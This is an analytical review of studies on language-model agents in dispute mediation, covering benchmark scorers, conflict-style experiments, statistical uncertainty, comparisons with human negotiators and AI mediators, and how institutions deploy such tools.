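In ProMediate's scorer, GPT-4.1 extracts each party's position on each issue from what the party has said, then rates how well each pair of positions fits together. Liu and colleagues had computer science students check 200 extracted positions, and the students judged 83.5% correct, 11% wrong and 5.5% doubtful. Each rating needs two positions, so if the errors are independent, both are correct about 70% of the time (0.835²). A wrong position also stays in the record until the party mentions that issue again.

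In a second check, students read two passages from the same conversation and decided whether agreement had risen or fallen. Their answers matched the scorer's in 91% of 200 pairs.

Yun and colleagues got a much worse result for ProMediate's scorer when they tested it against their own. Two graduate students, trained and supervised by a researcher with a background in negotiation, rated 1,844 short exchanges from 144 SoCRATES conversations. ProMediate's scores correlated with the students' ratings at 0.37, compared with 0.82 for the SoCRATES scorer. For the last exchange in each conversation, which matters most for consensus gain, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.80.

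Both results can be true because the students in the first test only had to say which of two passages showed more agreement. That is easier than placing every exchange on a five-point scale, especially if the passages differ widely. But easy pairs can't be the whole explanation. If scores follow a bell curve, a scorer with a correlation of 0.37 puts two random passages in the right order about 62% of the time. To reach 91%, the passages would have to differ by almost five standard deviations on the scorer's own scale, which would be extraordinary.

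Another difference is that Liu and colleagues compared passages within one conversation, while Yun and colleagues pooled exchanges from many. A scorer that is too generous in one conversation and too harsh in another can still detect whether each is improving, so it would do well on Liu's test but badly on Yun's.

Yun and colleagues also don't seem to have tested quite the same scorer. They say ProMediate rates every issue on every turn, which lets irrelevant talk affect the score. The original does rate issues repeatedly, but it keeps a party's last known position when an issue doesn't come up. They also used a single scale from 1 to 5 instead of ProMediate's five separate ratings, and apparently ran their scorer on DeepSeek-V3.2 instead of GPT-4.1. The original scorer may therefore be better than 0.37.

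The 0.82 may be somewhat inflated too. The graduate students used the same rubric as the SoCRATES scorer, including its rule that an issue keeps its previous score until someone mentions it. A scorer that follows this rule has an advantage over one that doesn't. But the rule can't explain all of the agreement, because untrained crowdworkers did the same task and their scores correlated with the students' at only 0.33.

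Each team designed the test for its own method, and both methods passed. The SoCRATES scorer has the better evidence, since its test used finer distinctions and the scorer still reached 0.79 when Qwen3-235B replaced DeepSeek-V3.2. A group with no stake in either method could settle how far to trust the scores by rating dialogues from both testbeds with its own rubric.

Random scoring errors partly cancel out over many conversations, so they would mostly hide small effects such as the 3.8 points that ProMediate's social mediator added with competing parties. A consistent error, such as rating polite talk too highly, doesn't cancel out. SoCRATES's formula also magnifies small errors when the parties already nearly agree.

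### A consensus score of 33, or of 3

AgentMediation includes two sets of DeepSeek-V3 results for groups that share a style. In each cell, the first number comes from the main experiment and the second from the later experiments on 100 sampled cases.

| Style of every party | Success rate | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default agents) | 82% / 92% | 54.8 / 56.8 | 71.0 / 73.8 | 24.0 / 26.8 |
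| Competing | 11% / 8% | 35.0 / 14.9 | 33.0 / 3.0 | 64.0 / 89.5 |
| Collaborating | 99% / 98% | 61.1 / 68.9 | 76.3 / 82.0 | 19.0 / 16.3 |
| Compromising | 99% / 99% | 58.7 / 67.4 | 75.3 / 79.8 | 19.3 / 20.0 |
| Avoiding | 37% / 36% | 44.7 / 29.5 | 60.8 / 30.0 | 25.5 / 41.0 |
| Accommodating | 97% / 95% | 53.4 / 47.2 | 75.5 / 75.5 | 16.8 / 18.0 |

For competing groups, consensus is 33.0 in one experiment and 3.0 in the other. Chen and colleagues don't comment on the difference.

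Chance can't explain the 30-point difference, even if the two experiments used different cases. If the ratings were as scattered as possible, with every mediation scoring either 0 or 100, the standard error of the difference would still be only about 5 points. The model's randomness is an even less likely cause, because Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next word each time.

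Something in the set-up probably changed between the two experiments. Default agents got nearly the same ratings in both, while most of the styled groups moved further from the default ratings, the difficult ones downwards and the helpful ones upwards. A stricter judge would probably have changed the default ratings too. My best guess is that the style instruction became stronger, which would affect only agents that have a style. But avoiding groups settled equally often in both experiments, which counts against this, though their consensus score halved. Perhaps the new wording changed how they talked more than what they accepted.

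The score of 3.0 is also strange because every party accepted the proposal in eight of the 100 mediations. Each step on the judge's scale is worth 25 points, so an average of 3.0 means that the judge awarded only 12 steps above "very low" across all 100. Even if all 12 steps went to the eight mediations that ended in acceptance, their average would be halfway between "low" and "medium". The judge reads the dialogue and the proposal but doesn't see whether the parties accepted, so it may have been rating how bitter the talks were. If so, its consensus score is a poor guide to whether there was a deal.

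The order of the styles is much more stable than the size of the gaps between them. The six rows rank in the same order by satisfaction in both experiments, and competing always has the lowest consensus, followed by avoiding. But competing lowers consensus by 38 points in one experiment and 71 in the other, so neither figure is a good estimate of how much harm the style does.

GLM-4-Plus doesn't provide a second check, because Chen and colleagues evidently reused its earlier fixed-style results in the later experiment. The two sets are identical to two decimal places. Their shorter AAAI conference version omits the later experiments on style, so its readers see only the 33.

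### How much can 100 cases show?

AgentMediation's main experiment almost certainly used 100 cases per condition, since nearly all its consensus scores are multiples of 0.25. The few exceptions, such as 70.96 for default agents, also fit 100 cases if one of the answers was unusable.

If the true success rate is p and there are n cases, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of the 29% success rate with one competing party is √(0.29 × 0.71 / 100), or 4.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the rate. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works better near 0% and 100%.

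| Style | One party | Every party |
|---|---|---|
| None (default agents) | 82% (73 to 88) | 82% (73 to 88) |
| Competing | 29% (21 to 39) | 11% (6 to 19) |
| Collaborating | 93% (86 to 97) | 99% (95 to 100) |
| Compromising | 95% (89 to 98) | 99% (95 to 100) |
| Avoiding | 54% (44 to 63) | 37% (28 to 47) |
| Accommodating | 88% (80 to 93) | 97% (92 to 99) |

Competing is clearly worse than everything else, including avoiding, which is 25 points better in the one-party condition, with a margin of error of 13 points. Avoiding is also clearly worse than having no style. The differences among collaborating, compromising and accommodating could all be due to chance.

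Trying every style on the same 100 cases would make the comparison more precise, but collaborating and compromising would still be tied. At best, compromising settled the same 93 cases as collaborating and two more, and two extra cases would both favour the same style half the time by luck alone. Matching cases could matter more for the setup with one accommodating party. Its six-point lead over default agents isn't significant if the two were tested on different cases, but would be if it settled every case that default agents did, plus six more. Chen and colleagues would have to publish case-by-case results to show this.

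The benefit of the helpful styles is also less certain than the intervals suggest, because default agents succeeded 82% of the time in one experiment and 92% in the other. When every party has a helpful style, the success rate is 15 to 17 points above the default in the first experiment but only 3 to 7 points above it in the second. Competing lowers the success rate sharply in both, by 71 and 84 points.

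The paper's significance tests don't help much with these questions. The paper marks significance for the ratings but not for the success rates. Its chi-squared test compares how two conditions spread their ratings over the five levels, not their averages. In the one-party condition, for example, the satisfaction score for accommodating (54.2) counts as significantly different from the score for compromising (55.7), but the score for collaborating (57.7) doesn't, even though it is further away. Parties in the same dispute also rate the same proposal, so their satisfaction ratings aren't independent.

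More cases would narrow the intervals but would not show what happens with a different prompt. All 100 competing parties presumably received the same instruction, so the experiment tested only one wording of each style across the 100 disputes. If a change of wording did move consensus from 33 to 3, wording matters much more than the number of cases. Testing five paraphrases of each instruction on 20 cases each would take no more runs and would show how much the scores depend on wording.

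ProMediate runs each of six cases five times per condition, so the 30 conversations are not independent. If mediation happens to suit one case, all five of its runs will benefit.

SoCRATES has the best evidence on repeatability. Yun and colleagues ran every mediator three times on the 40 original disputes. The least stable mediator's average consensus gain varied by 6.8 points either side of the middle of its range. The smallest loss that competing caused was 18.9 points, so run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain that loss. But they repeated only the mediated talks, and apparently compared all three runs with the same unmediated run. If that run was unusual, it would shift all three results together, and the spread wouldn't reveal the error. They also ran the conflict-style tests only once.

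### One model in several roles

In AgentMediation's main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 plays the parties and the mediator, states how satisfied the parties are, decides whether they accept and judges the result. These are separate calls, but they share the model's biases. If the model portrays the avoiding style as polite stalling and also tends to rate polite stalling as progress, it would wrongly give avoiding groups a good score, and nothing in the experiment would reveal the error.

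The same problem makes agreement between the scores less convincing. One model produced the satisfaction, acceptance and consensus scores after reading the same transcript, so a single misreading could affect all three. When competing lowers all three together, the drops are not independent evidence.

A judge might also favour its own writing. In one ProMediate case, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate three mediators from 1 to 5. It gave 4.84 to the mediator running on GPT-4.1, 3.87 to the one on o4-mini and 3.79 to the one on Claude Sonnet 4, although o4-mini raised consensus the most. GPT-4.1 may have mediated well in ways the consensus score didn't measure, and one case isn't enough to show whether it favoured itself. Students who checked the ratings agreed with GPT-4.1 90% of the time on whether an intervention was poor, middling or good, but most of the scores were 4 or 5, and the paper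 doesn't say whether agreement was lower for GPT-4.1's own interventions.

In SoCRATES, DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the parties, scores the talks, and is also one of the eight mediators. It ranked third as a mediator, so any advantage from familiarity wasn't enough to put it first.

Tests with other models remove some of these doubts. Chen and colleagues' experiment with GLM-4-Plus makes it very unlikely that the harm from competing is specific to DeepSeek-V3. But they changed the model that plays the parties and don't say whether they also changed the judge. If GLM-4-Plus took over every role, a model was still judging its own output.

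Changing one role at a time is more informative, and Yun and colleagues did this twice. When Qwen3-235B rescored the same conversations, the average consensus gain rose only from 25.9% to 26.5%, and the rankings mostly agreed (a rank correlation of 0.79). They agreed much less on timeliness, with a correlation of 0.41. When Qwen3-235B played the parties instead, the gains changed in size, but the mediators still did better on the original disputes than in the harder conditions. This second test covered only three mediators.

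Neither test removes errors that the models share. Two agreeable chat models might both play conflict too politely and both overrate politeness when scoring it. AgentMediation's judges agreed closely in their consensus scores, which could be because they shared such a bias or because they were all accurate.

Human comparisons could expose a shared error, but the ones in AgentMediation don't involve conflict styles. Chen and colleagues asked legal experts to reconstruct 20 real mediations, then had experts compare each reconstruction with a simulation on 18 points, such as whether the parties stated their claims clearly. On 16 of the points, most comparisons were ties. The paper concludes that the simulations are mostly indistinguishable from real mediation. But the court records omit the actual talks, so the experts compared the simulations with talks that lawyers had invented. All the simulated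 parties were default agents, so the test can't show whether a competing agent resembles a competing person, and the checks on style fidelity don't show this either.

Some results can be scored without a judge. For example, a short program could use ProMediate's private rankings to check whether a party ended with its first choice or its last. Politeness couldn't raise that score, although a language model would still make the concessions.

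## What do the results say about AI agents in real disputes?

Nearly all the results so far come from agents talking to other agents. How far these results apply to real disputes depends partly on whether simulated parties behave like people.

Chen and colleagues had experts compare AgentMediation's simulations with lawyers' reconstructions of 20 real mediations, and most comparisons were ties. But on how well the parties communicated, experts preferred the simulation in ten disputes and the reconstruction in one. On avoiding offensive language, the split was six to one. The simulated parties apparently came across as clearer, and perhaps politer, than the ones the lawyers had imagined, though real parties may well be less clear and less polite than either.

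In another test, DeepSeek-V3 and three legal experts each wrote the next line of 50 unfinished dialogues, 22 for a party and 28 for the mediator. GPT-4o rated how similar the lines were in meaning, from 0 to 1. The model's line scored 0.79 on average against the most similar expert's, while the two most similar experts scored 0.76 against each other. So the model writes roughly what a legal expert would write, but when the line is for a party, that may differ from what the real person would say.

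### The same dispute between people and between agents

KODIS, a public collection of disputes that paid online participants acted out, allows a more direct comparison. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believes the seller sent the wrong one, and wants a refund. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a nasty review of the other, and they have to agree on the refund, the reviews and who apologises.

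In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) took 248 of these dialogues and had each of four models act out the same dispute 250 times. They gave the agents a mix of personalities and priorities close to that of the human participants.

| Who played both parties | Average rounds | Ended in a walk-away | Average gap between the parties' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
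| People | 5.5 | 13% | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3 | 0% | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 22% | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.3 | 18% | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.6 | 53% | 13.5 |

With the same story and mix of personalities, the walk-away rate ranged from 0% to 53% across four models. That range is as wide as the 53-point drop in success that one competing party caused in AgentMediation. All four models are old, but nothing suggests that the rates would be closer together for newer ones.

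Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to people in its choice of moves. Kwon and colleagues sorted statements into types such as proposals, concessions, facts, threats and appeals to rules, then measured how much the mix differed between two conversations, from 0 (identical) to 1. Two human conversations differed by 0.127 on average. The average difference between a human conversation and one of Claude's was within 0.018 of that figure, while the other models were off by at least 0.10. But Claude's agents practically never walked away, so they can give a misleading picture of how often talks fail.

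The small gap between the parties' scores with Gemini 2.0 Flash may come partly from walk-aways, not just from even deals. Over half of its disputes ended in a walk-away, and if that counts as zero points for both sides, those disputes had no gap. The average gap in its completed deals would then be about 29 points, compared with 39 for people.

The agents also seemed angrier than people. Average anger, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29 for people, about 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and about 0.65 for Claude. I doubt the difference is really this large, because some of the classifier's anger scores look wrong. For example, it gave 0.87 to a message from a buyer played by Claude that begins "I appreciate you offering to remove your review" and then politely asks for an apology. It may be scoring any mention of a grievance as anger.

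### Agents may exaggerate their personalities

An experiment on conflict style measures what changes when a party behaves differently, so it isn't enough for agents to match the average person. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested whether personality traits have the same effects in agents as in people. They used the same 248 human dialogues, 500 simulated ones with GPT-4o mini, and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

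In all three models, more agreeable agents scored lower for themselves, by 2.5 to 4.5 points for each unit of agreeableness. No trait significantly predicted people's scores. People high in neuroticism were less likely to accept an offer, and none of the models reproduced this effect. However, only one side accepts the final offer, so this difference mostly shows which party accepted. No trait predicted whether people walked away.

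One would expect a stronger effect in agents because a prompt turns a tendency into an order. A person who scores high on agreeableness may still fight hard for a refund, but an agent described as "very kind" on every turn has little other guidance on how to behave. An instruction to compete or accommodate is even more direct, so the simulated styles probably have larger effects than the same tendencies have in people.

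The comparison isn't entirely fair to the agents, though. There were fewer human dialogues, so a modest effect in people could have gone unnoticed. Kwon and colleagues also made the apology more important to agreeable agents, to match a pattern in the human data. An agreeable buyer could therefore lose more points for not getting an apology, even if it bargained no more softly than other buyers.

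People usually began by establishing the facts, then moved on to their interests, proposals and concessions, whereas most of the models opened with proposals and conceded earlier. An agent with no style instruction may therefore already look somewhat accommodating when people would still be arguing about what happened.

### Do the styles have similar effects in people?

Experiments on human negotiators have tested something close to the conflict styles. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (2000) pools the results of 28 earlier studies to compare prosocial negotiators, who care about both sides' outcomes, with egoistic ones. It also takes into account their resistance to yielding.

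A negotiator's motive (prosocial or egoistic) and its resistance to yielding form a grid much like the Thomas-Kilmann one. A negotiator that resists yielding is roughly collaborating if it is prosocial and competing if it is egoistic. One that yields easily is accommodating if it is prosocial and closer to avoiding if it is egoistic.

Unless their resistance to yielding was low, prosocial negotiators argued less, solved more problems and reached deals worth more to the two sides combined. In Thomas-Kilmann terms, collaborating did better than competing, but accommodating had no such advantage over avoiding. Concern for the other side seems to create value only when negotiators also hold out for what they want.

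AgentMediation could not have detected this difference. In the earlier example, Sun and Gong might both accommodate and meet halfway for a total of 100 points, while two collaborators might find the deal worth 150. AgentMediation would count either deal as one successful mediation, which may be why its collaborating and accommodating groups have almost the same success rate (99% and 97%).

In *Negotiation processes and outcomes in prosocially and egoistically motivated groups* (1999), students negotiated a joint venture in groups of three, with either individual or team incentives. Groups with team incentives had fewer impasses, more trust among their members and more deals that benefited everyone.

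This fits the finding that competing does the most damage in AgentMediation. But the incentives changed what the students wanted, whereas a style prompt is meant to change only how a party pursues its interests. The students also had no mediator. Research on people therefore gives some support for the direction of the effect, but not for its size, a fall in success from 82% to 11% when everyone competes.

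### Can a language model mediate between people?

A model that mediates doesn't have to behave like a disputant, so it could be useful even if simulated parties are unrealistic. The first studies had people judge interventions in disputes that were already written down. *Robots in the Middle* (2024) used 50 invented disputes, and raters thought a model's choice of intervention was at least as good as a non-expert's in 62% of cases. The 62% includes ties, so it is a weaker result than a 62% win rate.

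Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, compared GPT-4 with novice mediators on KODIS disputes. Of 106 raters, 71 preferred the model's intervention and 35 the novice's. GPT-4 could also recognise disputes in trouble, rating the need to intervene at 5.5 out of 10 in those that ended in an impasse and 3.2 in those that didn't. These averages cover whole conversations, though, including the last few messages, when the trouble may have been obvious to anyone.

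The researchers then had novices mediate 98 new disputes live. The parties settled 81% of the time when the novice intervened and 77% when the novice stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Afterwards, GPT-4o read each dialogue and marked where it would have intervened. Of the half of disputes where the novice's timing was closest to the model's, 11% ended in an impasse, compared with 29% of the rest. Hale and colleagues conclude that novices do better the more they act like the model.

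Easy disputes could produce the same pattern. If the parties are friendly, neither the novice nor the model has much reason to speak, so their timing matches almost perfectly, and the parties settle anyway. A long, bitter dispute gives them more chances to differ, and the published formula adds up the differences without adjusting for length. The researchers also checked whether the two would have intervened for the same reasons, counting only disputes in which the novice spoke. Matching reasons also went with fewer impasses, which is better evidence but still only a correlation.

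In a later experiment, reported in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch had 164 people play the seller in live disputes against a GPT-4o buyer. Each dispute had a mediator based on GPT-5, a novice human mediator, or no mediator.

The impasse rate was 47% with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a novice mediator. Each group had about 55 disputes, so the AI mediator's seven-point advantage over no mediator has a margin of error of about 18 points, and it might prevent many impasses or none.

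The AI mediator seemed to calm people down. The share of negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 just before it spoke to 0.18 just after, and did not fall significantly with a novice mediator. People might have calmed down anyway, so Hale and Gratch also took the disputes that had no mediator and had the model mark where it would have intervened. Negative emotion did not drop significantly at those points. A language model rated the emotions, and its ratings matched people's moderately well for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but not at all for fear (0.03).

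The AI mediator suggested a trade-off after 38% of the parties' messages, compared with 7% for the novices. In disputes with a lot of room for trade-offs, the parties earned more points in total with the AI mediator than with a novice, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.056). That comparison leaves out disputes with no mediator, so it can't show that the AI mediator helped the parties earn more than they would have by themselves. Both kinds of mediator could also see how many points each side gave to each issue, which real parties rarely reveal.

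### Friendly preparation can make people less flexible

An AI mediator's manner can affect a dispute before the parties meet. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus had 38 students prepare for an argument with two fictional flatmates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to an AI mediator for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional human mediator.

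Trust and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts among students who talked to the AI mediator and those who talked to a professional. But 36.6% of the AI mediator's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the professionals'. After the conversations, students who had talked to the AI mediator rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important than before on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a professional rated them 0.36 points less important. Both sides will probably find it harder to give way on an issue that matters more to them after preparation.

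The affirming tone was fairly easy to change. Bergen and Kraus told the AI mediator to challenge vague answers and ask what would happen if a flatmate saw things differently. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Bergen and Kraus don't report whether the students also became more flexible, which is the result that would matter in a dispute.

The study used small groups of students, and none of them went on to negotiate. But the human mediators were professionals, unlike those in the KODIS experiments. Preparation is also a sensible place to try AI, because mediators often skip it. In a survey of more than 1,000 mediators that the paper cites, 34% held no substantive discussions before the first session in civil cases, and 61% held none in family cases.

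### How institutions use AI in 2026

Current AI tools mostly assist trained mediators rather than replace them, according to *AI Mediation*, a guide from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School. For example, they can search and summarise the large volumes of documents in a dispute. The American Arbitration Association's *AI in the Mediation Room* describes a large construction dispute in which the mediator used AI. The association provides arbitration and mediation services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

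One article labels litigation as competing, settlement as compromising and mediation as collaborating. These labels are useful for procedures, but they don't describe a party's conflict style. A landlord can compete just as hard in mediation as in court, and choosing mediation won't make the landlord's AI agent collaborative.

Trust in these tools is a poor measure of how well they work. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that, in a survey, arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who did not. Experience may have increased their trust, as the title suggests, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it.

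Jason Ward's *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (CBA National Magazine, 2026) argues that Canadian courts should host AI-assisted mediation for family disputes, and that almost everything needed already exists except the will to do it. In December 2026, the Denver company Resolution.inc (2026) announced a platform where businesses, customers and AI agents can resolve disputes by mutual agreement and mediation. This is only the company's description of its product, but disputes between agents on such a platform would resemble the simulations much more than a family mediation does.

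A provider could test its agent's conflict style by running the agent against competing, default and accommodating counterparts and recording how often the agent reached a deal and what it gave up. The provider would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, because the KODIS results differed so much between models.

The client clearly should see the results, but it is less obvious who else should. If Sun learns that Gong's agent tends to accommodate, Sun can hold out for more. It would make sense to tell the other side that it is dealing with an AI agent, but not how that agent bargains.

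A mediator works for both sides, so it has less reason to keep its methods secret. Bergen and Kraus's prompt told their AI mediator not to mention that it was an AI when it introduced itself, but to answer honestly if asked. I think an AI mediator in a real dispute should say that it is an AI at the start, because people may confide different things to a machine than to a person.

### An agent that acts for one party

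The case for letting an agent bargain alone is strongest when the stakes are low and the client can state a clear limit. Anthropic's market for employees' belongings met both conditions, but bargaining over used goods is quite different from a dispute about who lied.

The live KODIS experiment suggests that an agent can cause needless impasses even without an instruction to compete. Across all three conditions, 53% of the disputes between a human seller and the GPT-4o buyer ended in a walk-away. Hale and Gratch report a rate of about one in five when both parties in the same scenario are human. They gave the GPT-4o buyer the average priorities of human buyers, so unusual demands probably don't explain the difference.

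The two groups of disputes took place at different times, and perhaps under somewhat different rules, so the agent may not have caused the whole gap. The paper also doesn't report which side walked away. A cleaner test would randomly assign sellers to a human or an AI buyer with the same priorities. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might settle much more often.

An accommodating agent could concede too much at its client's expense. This is a realistic worry because agents prompted to be agreeable scored lower in all three models, although that prompt set a personality trait rather than a conflict style. An avoiding agent could let the deadline for a claim pass while still sounding reasonable.

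A minimum acceptable offer prevents only some of these failures. Suppose a tenant is owed an $800 deposit, and going to small claims court is worth about $500 after the cost and trouble. A $500 minimum stops an accommodating agent from accepting $300. But the agent could still take $510 when the landlord would have paid $700, and a competing agent could still reject $700. The agent should therefore get the tenant's approval before accepting any offer or rejecting one above $500.

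### An AI mediator

The experiments give reasonable support for using AI to suggest trade-offs and calm an argument, at least compared with untrained mediators. They don't show that it prevents impasses, or that it can replace a professional in a joint session.

The most worrying failure is an agreement that doesn't last, such as one that an accommodating Gong signs in a hurry and regrets a week later. This is more likely when Sun is competing, because asking Gong for another concession is then the quickest way to reach a deal. The AI mediator in the live experiment suggested trades more than five times as often as the novices did. Frequent suggestions help when both parties know what they want, but they could put pressure on someone who finds it hard to refuse.

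Role-played disputes can't show whether agreements last, because nobody actually has to pay a refund or move out. A trial with real disputes could randomly assign some of them to an AI-assisted mediator and check three months later whether the parties had kept their agreement and still thought it was fair. In the meantime, an easy safeguard would be to ask each party privately, before they sign, whether they find the terms acceptable.

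The mediator should also be able to end a mediation without a settlement. Some claims belong in court, and a party with a strong case may be right to refuse a poor offer. A provider that judges its mediator only by the settlement rate would have a reason to design it to push accommodating parties hardest.

### A simulation used to predict or train

A simulation could help a lawyer prepare for a mediation by suggesting objections the other side might raise, but its success rate does not forecast the outcome of a real case. In KODIS, the walk-away rate ranged from 0% to 53% depending only on the model, and choosing the wrong conflict style could change it just as much. If the lawyer has the simulated opponent compete when the real one would compromise, the simulation may predict failure and lead the client to go to court over a dispute that could have been settled.

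The fit between AgentMediation's results and well-known social theories doesn't show that the simulation captures how people behave, though Chen and colleagues cite it as a sign that it does. Language models were probably trained on textbooks that describe group polarization and the other theories, so they could reproduce the expected pattern whether or not real parties would follow it. A better test would use real disputes with known outcomes, some settled and some not, that were not in the model's training data. If the simulation can predict outcomes, it should reach a settlement more often in the disputes that really settled.

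Training is a more promising use, because a practice partner doesn't have to predict anything. Lin and colleagues found in 2014 that practising with automated agents improved people's behaviour in negotiation tasks. Those agents predate today's language models, so the result shows only that this kind of practice can work.

A practice partner with an unrealistic style could still teach bad habits. Someone who trains against an agent that concedes early may learn to make one more demand, and then cause an impasse with a person who would have settled. Training against an agent that walks away half the time may lead people to give in too soon. Varying both the model and the conflict style would make it harder to learn the quirks of one opponent. To find out whether the training worked, researchers would need to watch trainees negotiate with people afterwards and score both the number and value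 of their deals.
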